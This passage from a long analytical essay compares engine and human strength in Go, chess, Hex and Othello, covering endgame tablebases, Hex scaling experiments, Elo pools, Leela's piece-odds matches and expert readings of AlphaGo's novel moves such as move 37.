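| Go, 7 × 7 | about 8 × 10^22 | Black by 9 (Chinese rules), probably by 8 (Japanese rules); unproven | Black by 9 under both |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Draw | Draw |

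A larger board may also change the kind of thinking that people need. In a talk at the 2023 European Go Congress, Li (2023) rated the 7 by 7 board as harder than any ordinary Go problem. Human players never finished solving 8 by 8, and 9 by 9 is beyond their powers of calculation. Li said that players need only logic and arithmetic on small boards, but on the full board they rely on concepts such as thickness (how solid and influential a group of stones is), which no one can quantify. He thinks the most important technical gap between people and programs is in these judgements. If he is right, board size matters in Go mainly once it forces players to estimate instead of calculate, and doubling the number of positions beyond that point need not make much difference.

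Li's other example keeps the board the same size but changes the rules. In 8-Liberty Go, a lone stone has eight neighbouring points instead of the usual four. Players can still calculate, but their intuition is useless, and according to Li everyone becomes a novice. An expert's advantage over a beginner at Go depends on long practice with one set of rules, whatever the size of the board.

### Chess endings: correct play that nobody can follow

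Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but programs have solved its final stages. An endgame tablebase stores the result of every position with a given small number of pieces, counting the kings, so anyone can look up a perfect move.

To build a table for king and queen against king and rook, a program lists every arrangement of the four pieces, with each side to move. It marks each checkmate as a loss for the mated side. A position is a win for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The program applies these two rules repeatedly, working back one move at a time and recording each position's distance from the end, until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, and pawn promotions lead to endings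 with different pieces, so the tables for those endings have to be built first.

Four pieces allow at most 2 × 64^4 arrangements, or about 34 million, yet strong players struggled even with an ending this small. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, let them try to win with king and queen against king and rook, with his database playing the rook's side. Textbooks treated this as a routine win, but the database often defended by moving the rook away from its king, which the textbooks advised against, and players didn't know how to respond. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, bet that he could win within fifty moves from a position where perfect play needs 31, and failed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again from another position, and won the rook on the fiftieth move.

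Experts were overconfident about carrying out the win with a queen against a rook, but they knew it was a win. They misjudged the outcome of two bishops against a knight. For more than a century, chess players believed that a defensive setup published by Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz in 1851 saved the side with the knight. Thompson's five-piece tables showed in the 1980s that the bishops nearly always win, although they may need 66 moves to capture the knight. The defender can reach the setup but can be forced out of it. Players also thought that two bishops could generally draw against a queen by using another defensive setup. The queen usually wins by keeping them from reaching it, although the win can take 71 moves.

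Some older analysis held up better. In the early twentieth century, Alexey Troitzky worked out by hand when two knights can beat a lone pawn, an ending where the win can take 115 moves. Tablebases largely confirmed his results. His success with such a long and difficult ending suggests that some of the other errors came from a lack of study, since few people had much reason to spend years on two bishops against a knight.

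Six-piece endgames show the limits of human understanding more clearly. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found that a rook and knight can beat two knights in a line that takes 243 moves to reach the first decisive capture and 262 to reach checkmate. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer, played through Stiller's lines and compared the experience to having the meaning of life revealed in a language he couldn't understand. He thought a grandmaster would do no better in these endings than someone who had learned chess yesterday.

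In 2012 researchers in Moscow completed endgame tables for seven pieces on the Lomonosov supercomputer. The longest forced mate in these tables takes 549 moves, with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight. In 2022 Marc Bourzutschky reported an eight-piece win of 584 moves. He had computed only some of the possible piece combinations, so there may be longer wins. Both figures ignore the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The international chess federation relaxed that rule for certain endings in the 1980s, partly because of the databases, and later went back to fifty.

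The seven-piece tables cover about 4 × 10^14 positions, which is one in 10^30 of all chess positions and about a millionth of the number in checkers. So perfect play can be hard for humans to understand even in a small space. The record-length wins are not representative, though. They are extremes picked from trillions of positions, and most wins are much shorter. A long win may also consist of one simple manoeuvre repeated many times. The longest known win grows from 262 moves with six pieces to 549 with seven, but a larger table also has more chances to contain an outlier.

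John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, made the most determined attempt to extract usable knowledge from the tables. In three books published in the 1990s, he searched Thompson's databases for landmarks, such as positions in which whoever has to move does worse. For rook and pawn against rook, he could sort positions by where the pawn stood, correct many errors in the older literature and give players practical guidance. For endings like two bishops against a knight, he could explain what each side was trying to do and which positions mattered. But neither he nor anyone else has found rules that would let a player work out each move in the long sequences between those positions. The tables always give a right move, but often the only reason for it seems to be that every alternative fails.

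This kind of play had worried Donald Michie since the early demonstrations. Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh, argued that people can work safely only with programs whose reasoning falls inside a "human window". A table of every position falls outside it because the table is too large to memorise and contains no explanations. A chess player who doesn't understand the database loses only a bet, but if a similar system ran a power station or an air-defence network, its operators couldn't tell a brilliant decision from a malfunction. Michie wanted programmers to give up some efficiency for rules that people could check.

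His group also tested whether study would help. In the mid-1980s John Roycroft, one of the world's leading authorities on chess endings, studied two bishops against a knight with the database and then had to win against its perfect defence. He improved but did not master the ending, even though he could look up the correct move for any position while studying and the ending has at most about two billion arrangements of the pieces. This was a very small experiment, with only one expert and one ending.

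### Hex: the same rules on bigger boards

Comparing checkers with Othello, or one chess ending with another, changes the pieces or rules along with the size. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) comes closest to a controlled test. It kept the rules of Hex fixed and varied the board from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks by self-play, each for one board size, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and calculated Elo ratings by having snapshots for the same board size play one another, with 1,024 games per pair.

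Jones measured these ratings against MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. He set MoHex's rating at zero, so an agent's rating showed how far it fell short of perfect play. His best agents matched MoHex on every board. On the largest board, training an agent to nearly MoHex's level took just under three hours on a single graphics card.

Between random and perfect play, a simple formula gives the best rating R that an agent could reach on an n by n board after C arithmetic operations of training:

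R ≈ 510 log₁₀ C − 430n − 4400.

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 510 points. Each step up in board size subtracts 430 points, so an agent needs 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute to make up the loss. Over the six steps from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, this comes to a factor of roughly 120,000.

If every cell can be empty, black or white, going from an 8 by 8 Hex board to a 9 by 9 one multiplies the possible arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million. The compute needed for perfect play goes up only sevenfold. The networks clearly learn some regularities in Hex rather than each position separately, and these let them cover the extra positions with fairly little extra compute. Anyone who used the number of positions to predict how much harder the larger board would be for a machine would greatly overestimate it.

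Jones found no sudden jumps in performance, either as compute increased or as the board grew. A jump with compute might have meant that an agent had hit on a key insight, and a jump at a certain board size might have meant that the game had become complex enough to contain one. Curves fitted to small boards predicted performance on larger ones well. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of the games. It would win equally often if both players drew random numbers, it drew twice as many as its opponent, and the highest number won. Jones suggested that each agent may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, but he cautioned that the match might be a coincidence. A smooth curve can't rule out new ideas, because Elo measures only how often an agent wins.

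*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found a similar relation between compute and Elo in Connect Four and in Pentago, another game about making lines. This suggests the effect of compute is more general, but it provides less evidence about the effect of board size, which Jones set out to vary.

His experiment also shows that larger boards leave more room for skill. The distance between random and perfect play grows with each step up in board size, by 500 Elo points in Jones's summary, although his fitted equation implies about 270. No human experts took part, so we don't know where people would fall in that range. Testing whether board size widens the gap between people and machines would require rating strong Hex players against the same perfect opponent on each board. If the machine plays perfectly on every board, as Jones's best agents nearly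 did, the gap widens if people fall any further behind perfect play as the board grows. If the machine has a fixed amount of training, the gap widens only if people lose more than 430 points per step against perfect play. They might well lose less, because people can apply much of what they learn on one board to the next, while Jones's agents had to learn each board from scratch.

The history of computer Hex suggests that a larger strategy space can help humans against programs. MoHex could play perfectly on small boards, but Jones notes that programs didn't overtake people on large ones until 2020.

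## Matches, handicaps and draws: how far engines are ahead

Jones could measure his Hex agents against a perfect opponent. Chess and full-board Go have none, so we have to estimate the engines' lead by comparing ratings, handicapping the engine until the games become even, or looking at how often the strongest players draw.

### Chess ratings come from two separate pools

FIDE, the international chess federation, ranks Magnus Carlsen first among human players on its December 2026 list with 2804 points, while Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura each have 2792 (Sportal.bg, *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, 2026). CCRL, a volunteer group that rates engines by playing them against one another, had Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in May, in games with about two minutes per player plus one second per move (CCRL, 2026). The 988-point difference gives Carlsen an expected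 score of about 3.4 points in a thousand games.

Another engine list, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), gives a very different answer. It lists the newer Stockfish 18 at 3829 in Chess324, which shuffles some of the pieces behind the pawns, and at 4093 in Fischer Random, which shuffles all of them. From those ratings, Carlsen could expect 2.7 and 0.6 points per thousand games, respectively. In slower games of ordinary chess, Stockfish 17.1 is rated only about 3600, which would give him about ten points per thousand.

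The answers differ this much because an Elo rating has no natural zero. If CCRL added 300 points to every engine's rating, predictions for games between engines would stay the same, but Carlsen's expected score against them would fall by a factor of more than five. Only games between people and engines could show how the human and engine scales line up, and top players now hardly ever play serious games against top engines on equal terms. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* subtracts an older rating of Carlsen's, 2839, from Stockfish's 3545 and infers that he would lose the overwhelming majority of games. That is surely right, but the 706-point difference doesn't measure the gap in strength, because the two ratings are on separate scales.

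Engine ratings may also exaggerate differences in strength compared with human ratings. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and chess programmer, says in *elo ratings in stockfish* that they are known to do this. If he is right, a 100-point lead on an engine list is worth less than 100 points against people. The Stockfish team calls rating its engine on a human scale "an almost impossible task".

In 2020 the team estimated the engine's lead in terms of thinking time. It calculated that Stockfish 11, on a four-core processor, would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's time, or 7.2 seconds for the whole game against the champion's two hours. The engine has improved a great deal since. According to its developers, version 18 gained up to 46 points on version 17, and version 19 gained up to 44 more.

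### Go ratings depend mostly on games between programs

DeepMind rated four versions of AlphaGo on one Elo scale in its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. The version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 3144, and the one that beat the South Korean star Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3739. AlphaGo Master, from early 2017, was rated 4858, and AlphaGo Zero 5185. Lee lost his match 4–1, which corresponds to a deficit of about 240 points and would place him near 3500 on this scale. On that estimate, AlphaGo Zero was almost 1,700 points ahead of him, compared with a gap of roughly 1,000 points between Stockfish and Carlsen in chess.

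But only 240 of those points come from games against Lee, of which there were just five. The rest come from games between programs, mostly related ones. A program that trains against itself may get especially good at beating players with a similar style, so its lead over an older version can be larger than its lead over other players. DeepMind included the matches against Fan and Lee in its calculation because the ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

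Master played many top professionals directly around New Year 2017, winning all 60 of its fast online games. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row about one time in twenty. Master's lead was therefore probably at least 500 points, but we can't tell from an unbroken run of wins whether it was 600 or 1,600.

KataGo's ratings are even harder to compare with human ratings. Its strongest networks are rated above 13,000 on the project's training site. The scale starts near zero with a network that plays at random, and the ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, so subtracting a professional's rating from them would be meaningless.

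### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Handicap games avoid most of these problems because people and engines play each other. The handicap at which a player scores half the points directly measures how far that player is behind the engine, at least under those conditions.

The best recent evidence comes from versions of Leela Chess Zero that start with pieces missing, a handicap called odds. Kaufman runs them on his home computers, and people play against them on Lichess. By December 2025 the engines had played more than a million games.

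The table below gives the main results. A time control of 3+2 means each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds per move. The table gives points where only those are available.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time control | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster, 2024 | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, grandmaster, 2024 | slower than 3+2 | 0, 3, 1 |
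| A knight | Awonder Liang, same match | 3+2 | 6, 4, 0 |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster, 2025 | blitz | 14–2 in points |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, 2025 | mostly 3+2 | 39, 11, 9 |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166, 2025 | 90+30 for the humans | 18, 8, 5 |
| A queen, for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster, 2026 | 3+1 | 14–20 in points |
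| A queen | Levy Rozman, international master, 2025 | 5+3 | 2–3 in points |
| A queen | Hikaru Nakamura | bullet (even faster than blitz) | drawn match |

At knight odds, the result depends heavily on how much time the human has. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports the lopsided match against Lenderman. The match against Liang began at 10+5, and he could ask for a different speed after every two games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the total score and the 3+2 score, which together show that Liang lost only at 3+2, the fastest speed. Joel Benjamin then played an eight-game match at classical speed, with an hour or more for each player. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes Kaufman reporting that Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left, which guaranteed him at least a tie.

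An extra rook helps people less than one might expect. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose his match against Leela, which played without a rook. Nakamura had White in eight of the fourteen games, but Leela ran on faster hardware than in the knight match. In blitz games at rook odds against top-50 grandmasters, probably including Nakamura's games, Leela performed at about 2909. That is above Carlsen's rating, though his is for classical chess.

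The fairest test of slow play took place at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players sat in the same room, which made cheating difficult, and could win prize money. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), those given a rook's head start included two international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Leela played up to twelve games at once at blitz speed, while the humans had ninety minutes each. It scored 71%, a performance rating of 2321. Its real performance may be higher, because twelve of the seventeen players were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often stronger than their ratings.

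No human won a rook-odds game with less than 97% accuracy, as Lichess measures it, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponents overlooked something, usually a deep tactic that masters can find if they have time. After one serious mistake, a few smaller ones were generally enough to lose the game. This fits Sanders's description of engines as doing what good players do, but more consistently.

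From these games, Kaufman estimates that Leela would be an even match for a player rated about 2400 in classical chess if it started without a rook, and for one rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. Both estimates rest on few games and apply to Leela playing quickly on a single graphics card.

### Testing the queen-odds estimate

Sanders reasoned that AlphaZero, rated about 3500, would play at about 1500 without its queen, because a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points. (Counting the queen as the usual nine pawns gives 1700.) If he were right, a queenless engine would score about half a point in a hundred games against an international master rated 2400.

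Sanders's estimate is roughly 900 points too low for blitz. By the end of 2025, a person needed almost the strength of an international master just to break even with Leela's queen-odds version. The developers had first offered this version for lower-rated players, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Rozman won his match by only one point, according to Kaufman, whom Restrepo (2025) quotes in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Nine months later the program received a new network that made it about 50 points stronger in tests against other programs, according to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

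Leela also resists well at odds of its queen for the opponent's knight. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore it over thirty consecutive blitz games. Masters and grandmasters, most of whom had practised at faster speeds, played more than 400 games at 3+1. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Xiong, who has a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, came out ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32. Beating Leela took more than seventy moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were only a piece ahead.

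Sanders's estimate looks much better for slow games. In Jerusalem, Leela played five classical games without its two knights and had a performance rating of 1743, or 1813 if a game interrupted by a computer crash is counted as a win. Three of the games were against children who were probably underrated, and Kaufman suspects that the break-even rating for established adults is closer to 2000. The queen is a larger handicap than two knights, so the break-even rating at queen odds should be lower. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then win nearly every classical game at queen odds, as Sanders predicted, but this extrapolates from five games at a different handicap.

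Kaufman values the knight at about three pawns in the starting position, the rook at four and the queen at eight. With his values, the rule of 200 points per pawn can be compared with all three handicaps:

| Leela starts without | Rating by the rule, starting from 3500 | Break-even rating, classical | Break-even rating, blitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 2900 | about 2600 | higher than without a rook |
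| A rook | 2700 | about 2400 | about 2900 |
| A queen | 1900 | below 2000 (extrapolated) | close to international master |

In classical chess, the rule overestimates the engine's strength by about 300 points when the engine plays without a knight or a rook. In blitz, it underestimates the engine's strength without a rook or a queen. Changing the number of points per pawn wouldn't fix both errors, because raising it would make the blitz errors worse and lowering it would make the classical errors worse.

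The rule fails because the number of Elo points a piece is worth depends on the opponent. An engine would lose every game to a perfect player whether it started without a rook or without its queen, so giving up the queen instead of the rook would not make its results any worse. Between two beginners who leave pieces unprotected every few moves, a missing knight might hardly affect the result. The figure of 200 points can be right only for some range of players in between. Time matters for the same reason. Kaufman estimates that, at rook odds, strong players gain about 600 points by playing at 90+30 instead of 3+2, compared with about 500 in ordinary chess.

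An engine can also adapt its play to the handicap. Leela's odds versions avoid exchanging equal pieces, because that makes the opponent's material advantage relatively larger. In Kaufman's example, having 8 units against 9 is better than having 4 against 5. He reports that these versions do much better at odds than any normal engine, at least against programs trained on human games. AlphaZero learned only from games with a full set of pieces, so without its queen it would probably play worse than Leela's odds versions do, and closer to Sanders's estimate.

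### Go with two extra stones

In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player, Black, starts with two or more stones on the board, and White moves first. Strong programs estimate that fair compensation for White in an ordinary game under Chinese rules is about seven points, so Black's first move is worth about seven points. If Black gave up that move, the seven-point lead would become a seven-point deficit, so an extra turn is worth about fourteen. A two-stone handicap gives Black the ordinary first move plus one extra turn, or about 7 + 14 = 21 points. A third stone adds about fourteen more.

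In January 2018 Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, a two-stone handicap and beat him. In December 2019 Lee Sedol ended his career with three games against HanDol, a South Korean program. He won the first, with a two-stone handicap, after the program missed a capture. He lost the second, played without a handicap, and the third, in which he again had two stones. Lee gave HanDol 7.5 points of compensation in the handicap games, so his head start was closer to 13 or 14 points than to 21.

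One human win in three games suggests that two stones bring a top professional roughly within reach of a strong program, but three games can't show much more. HanDol's oversight in the first game also doesn't represent how well the best programs play. A long series with two and three stones against a program trained for handicap play, like the series Leela has played in chess, would be much more informative.

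In 2017 DeepMind reported a larger margin, saying that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. It cautioned that this figure applied to games between its programs, not to games against people, so Lee would not necessarily need more than three stones against Master, even though the earlier version was stronger than he was.

### Draws hide small differences in chess

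Almost everyone who studies chess expects good play to lead to a draw. In recent finals of the correspondence world championship, where players may use engines and spend days on a move, nearly all games have been draws. Decisive games still occur in the qualifying rounds, so engines and their users still occasionally make losing mistakes.

The share of draws in ordinary engine lists is much lower and less informative. On CCRL's blitz list, 45.9% of nearly two million games were draws, but the games involved 2,782 programs of widely varying strength, and weak programs usually lose to strong ones. When the strongest engines start from balanced positions, they draw so often that Stockfish's developers stopped using such positions for their main progress tests in 2023.

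Draws also compress the Elo scale near the top. Suppose that a perfect player wins a fraction w of its games against today's best engine and draws the others. Its average score is (1 + w)/2, which corresponds to a rating lead of

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 + w)/(1 − w)).

A perfect player that wins 10% of its games against an engine and draws the rest leads by only 35 Elo points, compared with 191 if it wins 50%. An engine that almost always draws from the usual starting position therefore has little room left to gain Elo there, even if it could still improve a lot in other positions.

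Engine testers avoid this by choosing openings that give White a clear advantage. A popular collection aims for an evaluation of about one pawn, close to the boundary between a win and a draw. The two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so the stronger one can win as White and draw as Black. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 won more than three times as many of these game pairs as it lost against version 18. From a balanced start, the same two engines would draw most of their games.

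Another remedy is to count only decisive games. If one engine wins 15 games, loses 5 and draws 80, its score is 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points. Without the draws, its score is 75%, a lead of 191 points. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Kaufman calls these ratings WILO, for wins and losses. Unlike ordinary Elo leads, WILO leads don't shrink when engines have more time and draw more games.

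A high draw rate doesn't prove that the engines play perfectly, since two programs might overlook the same winning plan, and correspondence players mostly consult the same few engines. But a correspondence player who found a plan that others had missed could win games with it, and months of analysis rarely turn one up. So the best engines have probably achieved most of the possible improvement over human play from the normal starting position. The handicap games show that this improvement is large. Even players who know that chess is a draw and know the right openings can lose a rook's worth of advantage over a game.

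### How far Go programs are from perfect play

Go has no comparable ceiling, because White receives a fractional number of points for moving second, which normally rules out draws. An engine that gains half a point on its rivals may start winning games it used to lose, whereas in chess a game that was drawn before a tiny improvement is usually still drawn after it.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how far the top programs are from perfect play on the full board. AlphaGo Zero's wins over Master showed that a program far stronger than human professionals could still be improved a lot, but not how much more improvement was possible after that. KataGo's evaluations on the 9 by 9 board have changed, which shows that a superhuman program can be wrong even on a small board, and the full board has four and a half times as many points. Some people have also beaten top programs with unusual strategies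 that a perfect player would easily handle.

Before AlphaGo, professionals commonly guessed that they would need two to four handicap stones against a perfect player. If the best programs can already give them two stones, the lower guesses imply that those programs are almost perfect. But the guesses may be too low, because the professionals had never seen play much better than their own. Also, two programs can both give a human two stones even when one of them beats the other nearly every time.

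### Is the lead larger in Go?

Elo figures suggest that engines are further ahead of humans in Go than in chess, with a gap of almost 1,700 points against about 1,000. But the Go figure depends mainly on games between versions of AlphaGo, and the chess figure on subtracting ratings from separate pools. Even if both were accurate, they would not measure the same thing, because a chess player who is slightly worse can often still draw.

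A longer game can also widen a rating gap, even if the extra moves contain no new ideas. Suppose the stronger player gains the same small amount per move on average in both games, with the same random variation. Over n moves, the total gain grows in proportion to n and the random variation in proportion to √n, so the gain relative to the variation grows in proportion to √n. With about 150 single moves in Go and 80 in chess, the stronger player's lead relative to chance would be nearly 40% larger in Go, though real errors are not this regular.

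Handicaps don't provide a common scale either, because nobody can say how many stones equal a knight. Testing each handicap between two equally strong engines wouldn't show which is larger, because either one would make the result almost certain. The conditions also differ. Most of the chess evidence comes from blitz, where people play far below their best, and the Go evidence consists of a few games against two programs that are no longer the strongest. At slow speeds, a champion might well beat Leela at knight odds, since Kaufman puts the break-even point some 200 points below Carlsen's rating.

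Even if better handicap data showed a larger lead in Go, it would not show that board size was the cause, because Go also has longer games and no draws. It also would not show that the programs won through ideas people had missed. In chess, Leela can start without a rook and still beat masters, mostly through tactics the masters could have found with more time.

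## Expert analysis: which engine ideas were new in Go and chess

Handicap games show how far ahead engines are, but not whether their moves contain ideas that people had missed. For that we depend mostly on experts who studied the games and described what surprised them. It matters whether anyone had played or recommended something similar before, whether experts could explain the move afterwards, and whether players took it up.

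### Move 37

The most famous surprise came in March 2016, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. On move 37 AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. It presses the enemy stone towards the edge, where the opponent usually gets some territory in return. Against a stone on the third line this is often a fair trade, because there is little room between that stone and the edge, but a shoulder hit on the fifth line leaves the opponent an extra line. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn from a very young age to use the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line.

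Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, put move 37 on his demonstration board and then moved the stone, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. A Go player describes this in *what was so great about move 37*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Lucas Baker was explaining the match to colleagues at DeepMind's London office and paused in surprise. Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo, told Dharna and colleagues that the group in the office spent the next hour or two "discussing and rationalizing" what the plan could be. Fan Hui, the European champion, needed only about ten seconds to see how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board, but he had been advising the AlphaGo team for months. Lee said the move changed his view of the program, and DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

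The move connected several positions that AlphaGo had left unfinished. Kierulf (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care*, on the day of the game, that AlphaGo had already broken convention twice. It left the bottom of the board at move 13, where professionals always extend first, and at move 15 it threatened to cut White's stones much earlier than usual. The shoulder hit made this work, and Black ended up with ten points of territory there. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* adds that the stone supported several weak groups at once and prepared later attacks. Lee said after the game, "At no time did I feel that I was leading" (British Go Association, *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!*, 2016).

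Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The chance that a human would play some move at least that unlikely must be higher, unless move 37 was the only such move available. About 325 points were still empty. If 300 of them had a chance of 1 in 10,000 each, a human would play one of those 300 about 3% of the time. Most empty points were probably much less likely to be played than that, so the true figure is lower.

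Google gave the same probability for move 37 and for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. According to Go Magic, later programs show that move 78 should not have worked and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it. So a move can be as improbable as move 37 and decide a game, yet still be unsound.

Move 37 still looks like a good move when analysed with stronger programs, but not like a stroke of genius. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. In the LessWrong thread, KataGo's main developer writes that a recent network assigns the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The evaluation hardly changes over the next few moves, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. This analysis is hard to reconcile with Silver's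 statement in his interview that the move created a pattern in the centre that eventually won the game.

The developer doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words. Its possible continuations are easy to see, and no deep tactic justifies the move. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 didn't have that intuition. If today's professionals have it, they probably learned it by practising with programs rather than from any stated principle.

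This needn't contradict Fan or Go Magic. They explained what the stone was for, which meets Sanders's low standard for understanding a move, but they gave no rule for when to play a fifth-line shoulder hit. Move 37 was therefore new in its setting, only partly explained, and perhaps no better than the alternatives. Silver says the idea is now part of Go knowledge, but KataGo's developer thinks several later surprises have affected professional play much more.

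### The early 3-3 invasion and the Magic Sword

The early 3-3 invasion, one of those later surprises, contradicted advice that teachers had given for generations. The reason it works is much easier to state than the reason for move 37.

Invading at the 3-3 point was an old technique in Go. The invader takes the corner, while the opponent builds a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that players disparaged the textbook sequence early in the game because the wall gives the opponent too much influence over the surrounding area. AlphaGo invaded early and left out the last exchanges of the sequence, and both choices were new. The omission makes the corner slightly less secure, but the opponent's wall is less solid, and the invader can either escape along the side or finish the sequence later. At least one professional had tried the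 idea in an official game by April 2017, when Baker and Fan published their account.

AlphaGo also found a new line in the "Magic Sword", a notoriously complicated family of joseki. Usually, one player gets the corner and the other gets the side. AlphaGo, as White, often let Black shut it in and build a powerful wall while it took territory. It then approached the wall, treating it as less valuable than it looked. Unless Black used a move to reinforce the wall, White could attack it. Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's top professionals, played this line in a tournament and won.

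Both ideas suggest that players had overvalued walls early in the game, and a player can learn that much from a few diagrams. But AlphaGo did not always prefer territory. In another game that Baker and Fan show, it let White have three corners in return for influence across the whole board. In a third, it played six stones in a row along the second line, which is a losing way to play according to a Go proverb. These stones gave Black four points and White both strength and influence, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo went on to win. The value of influence depends on the rest of the board, but knowing this general rule doesn't help much in choosing a move.

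Some of AlphaGo's puzzling moves come from what its developers trained it to do. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains that AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a move with a 90% chance of winning by two points over one with an 85% chance of winning by 50. A human who expects the strongest move to gain the most points may find this choice baffling until they know AlphaGo's aim.

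Professionals were enthusiastic about the new openings. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion whom Baker and Fan quote, said that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore." The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* reports that Ke Jie studied AlphaGo's moves after losing to it and then won 22 games in a row against humans. His streak is weak evidence that the ideas made him stronger, because he was already the world's best player, and a player with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 22 in a row about one time in ten.

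Players don't always understand the engine ideas they adopt. In the LessWrong thread, an average amateur describes corner variations that have practically disappeared at his level since AlphaGo. Playing these variations wouldn't lose him the game, but he and his opponents stopped because they had heard the moves were bad, though they lack the skill to see why.

### What AlphaGo Zero kept and what it dropped

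AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its standard openings provide independent evidence that human theory was sound, unlike those of the first AlphaGo, which learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, records which corner sequences AlphaGo Zero used during about 70 hours of training.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" shows five joseki (standard corner sequences) that were common among professionals and that AlphaGo Zero also found. It also shows five sequences that AlphaGo Zero favoured at different points in its training. After 10 hours, AlphaGo Zero preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, in a form that the paper calls common in professional play. Later it came to prefer a variation that professionals hadn't known.

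People have since made this result sound broader than it was. In the interview in *AI Finds A Way*, Silver says that over 40 days of training the program discovered all the joseki humans played. The published timeline shows five, from an earlier three-day run, although Silver may have been drawing on unpublished observations. The paper also dates each human joseki by its first appearance in a self-play game. AlphaGo Zero played about 68,000 such games an hour, and its developers added random variation to the opening moves so that it would explore. A single appearance therefore doesn't show that the program rated a sequence highly. The sequences it played most often are better evidence of which ones it did.

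A less famous result in the same paper suggests how much of human play survived. The researchers took positions from professional games and checked how often a network's top choice was the move the professional had played. The fully trained AlphaGo Zero network agreed 51.3% of the time, without any search. A network trained to imitate human players managed 54.3%. A smaller AlphaGo Zero network, after three days of training, agreed 49.0% of the time, so the stronger network was slightly closer to professionals. (Since it was also larger, we can't attribute the change to the extra training alone.)

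These percentages include many positions where any competent player would find the same move, for instance to save stones from capture. They also treat a harmless difference in move order the same as a radically new plan. But a program whose play was completely unlike human Go would be unlikely to agree with professionals so often.

AlphaGo Zero could also be slow to learn things that people find easy. A ladder is a diagonal chase across the board in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group and the other keeps extending it. Beginners learn early to trace its path by eye to see who will win. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only much later in training. The order in which a program learns ideas is therefore a poor guide to how difficult or deep they are for people.

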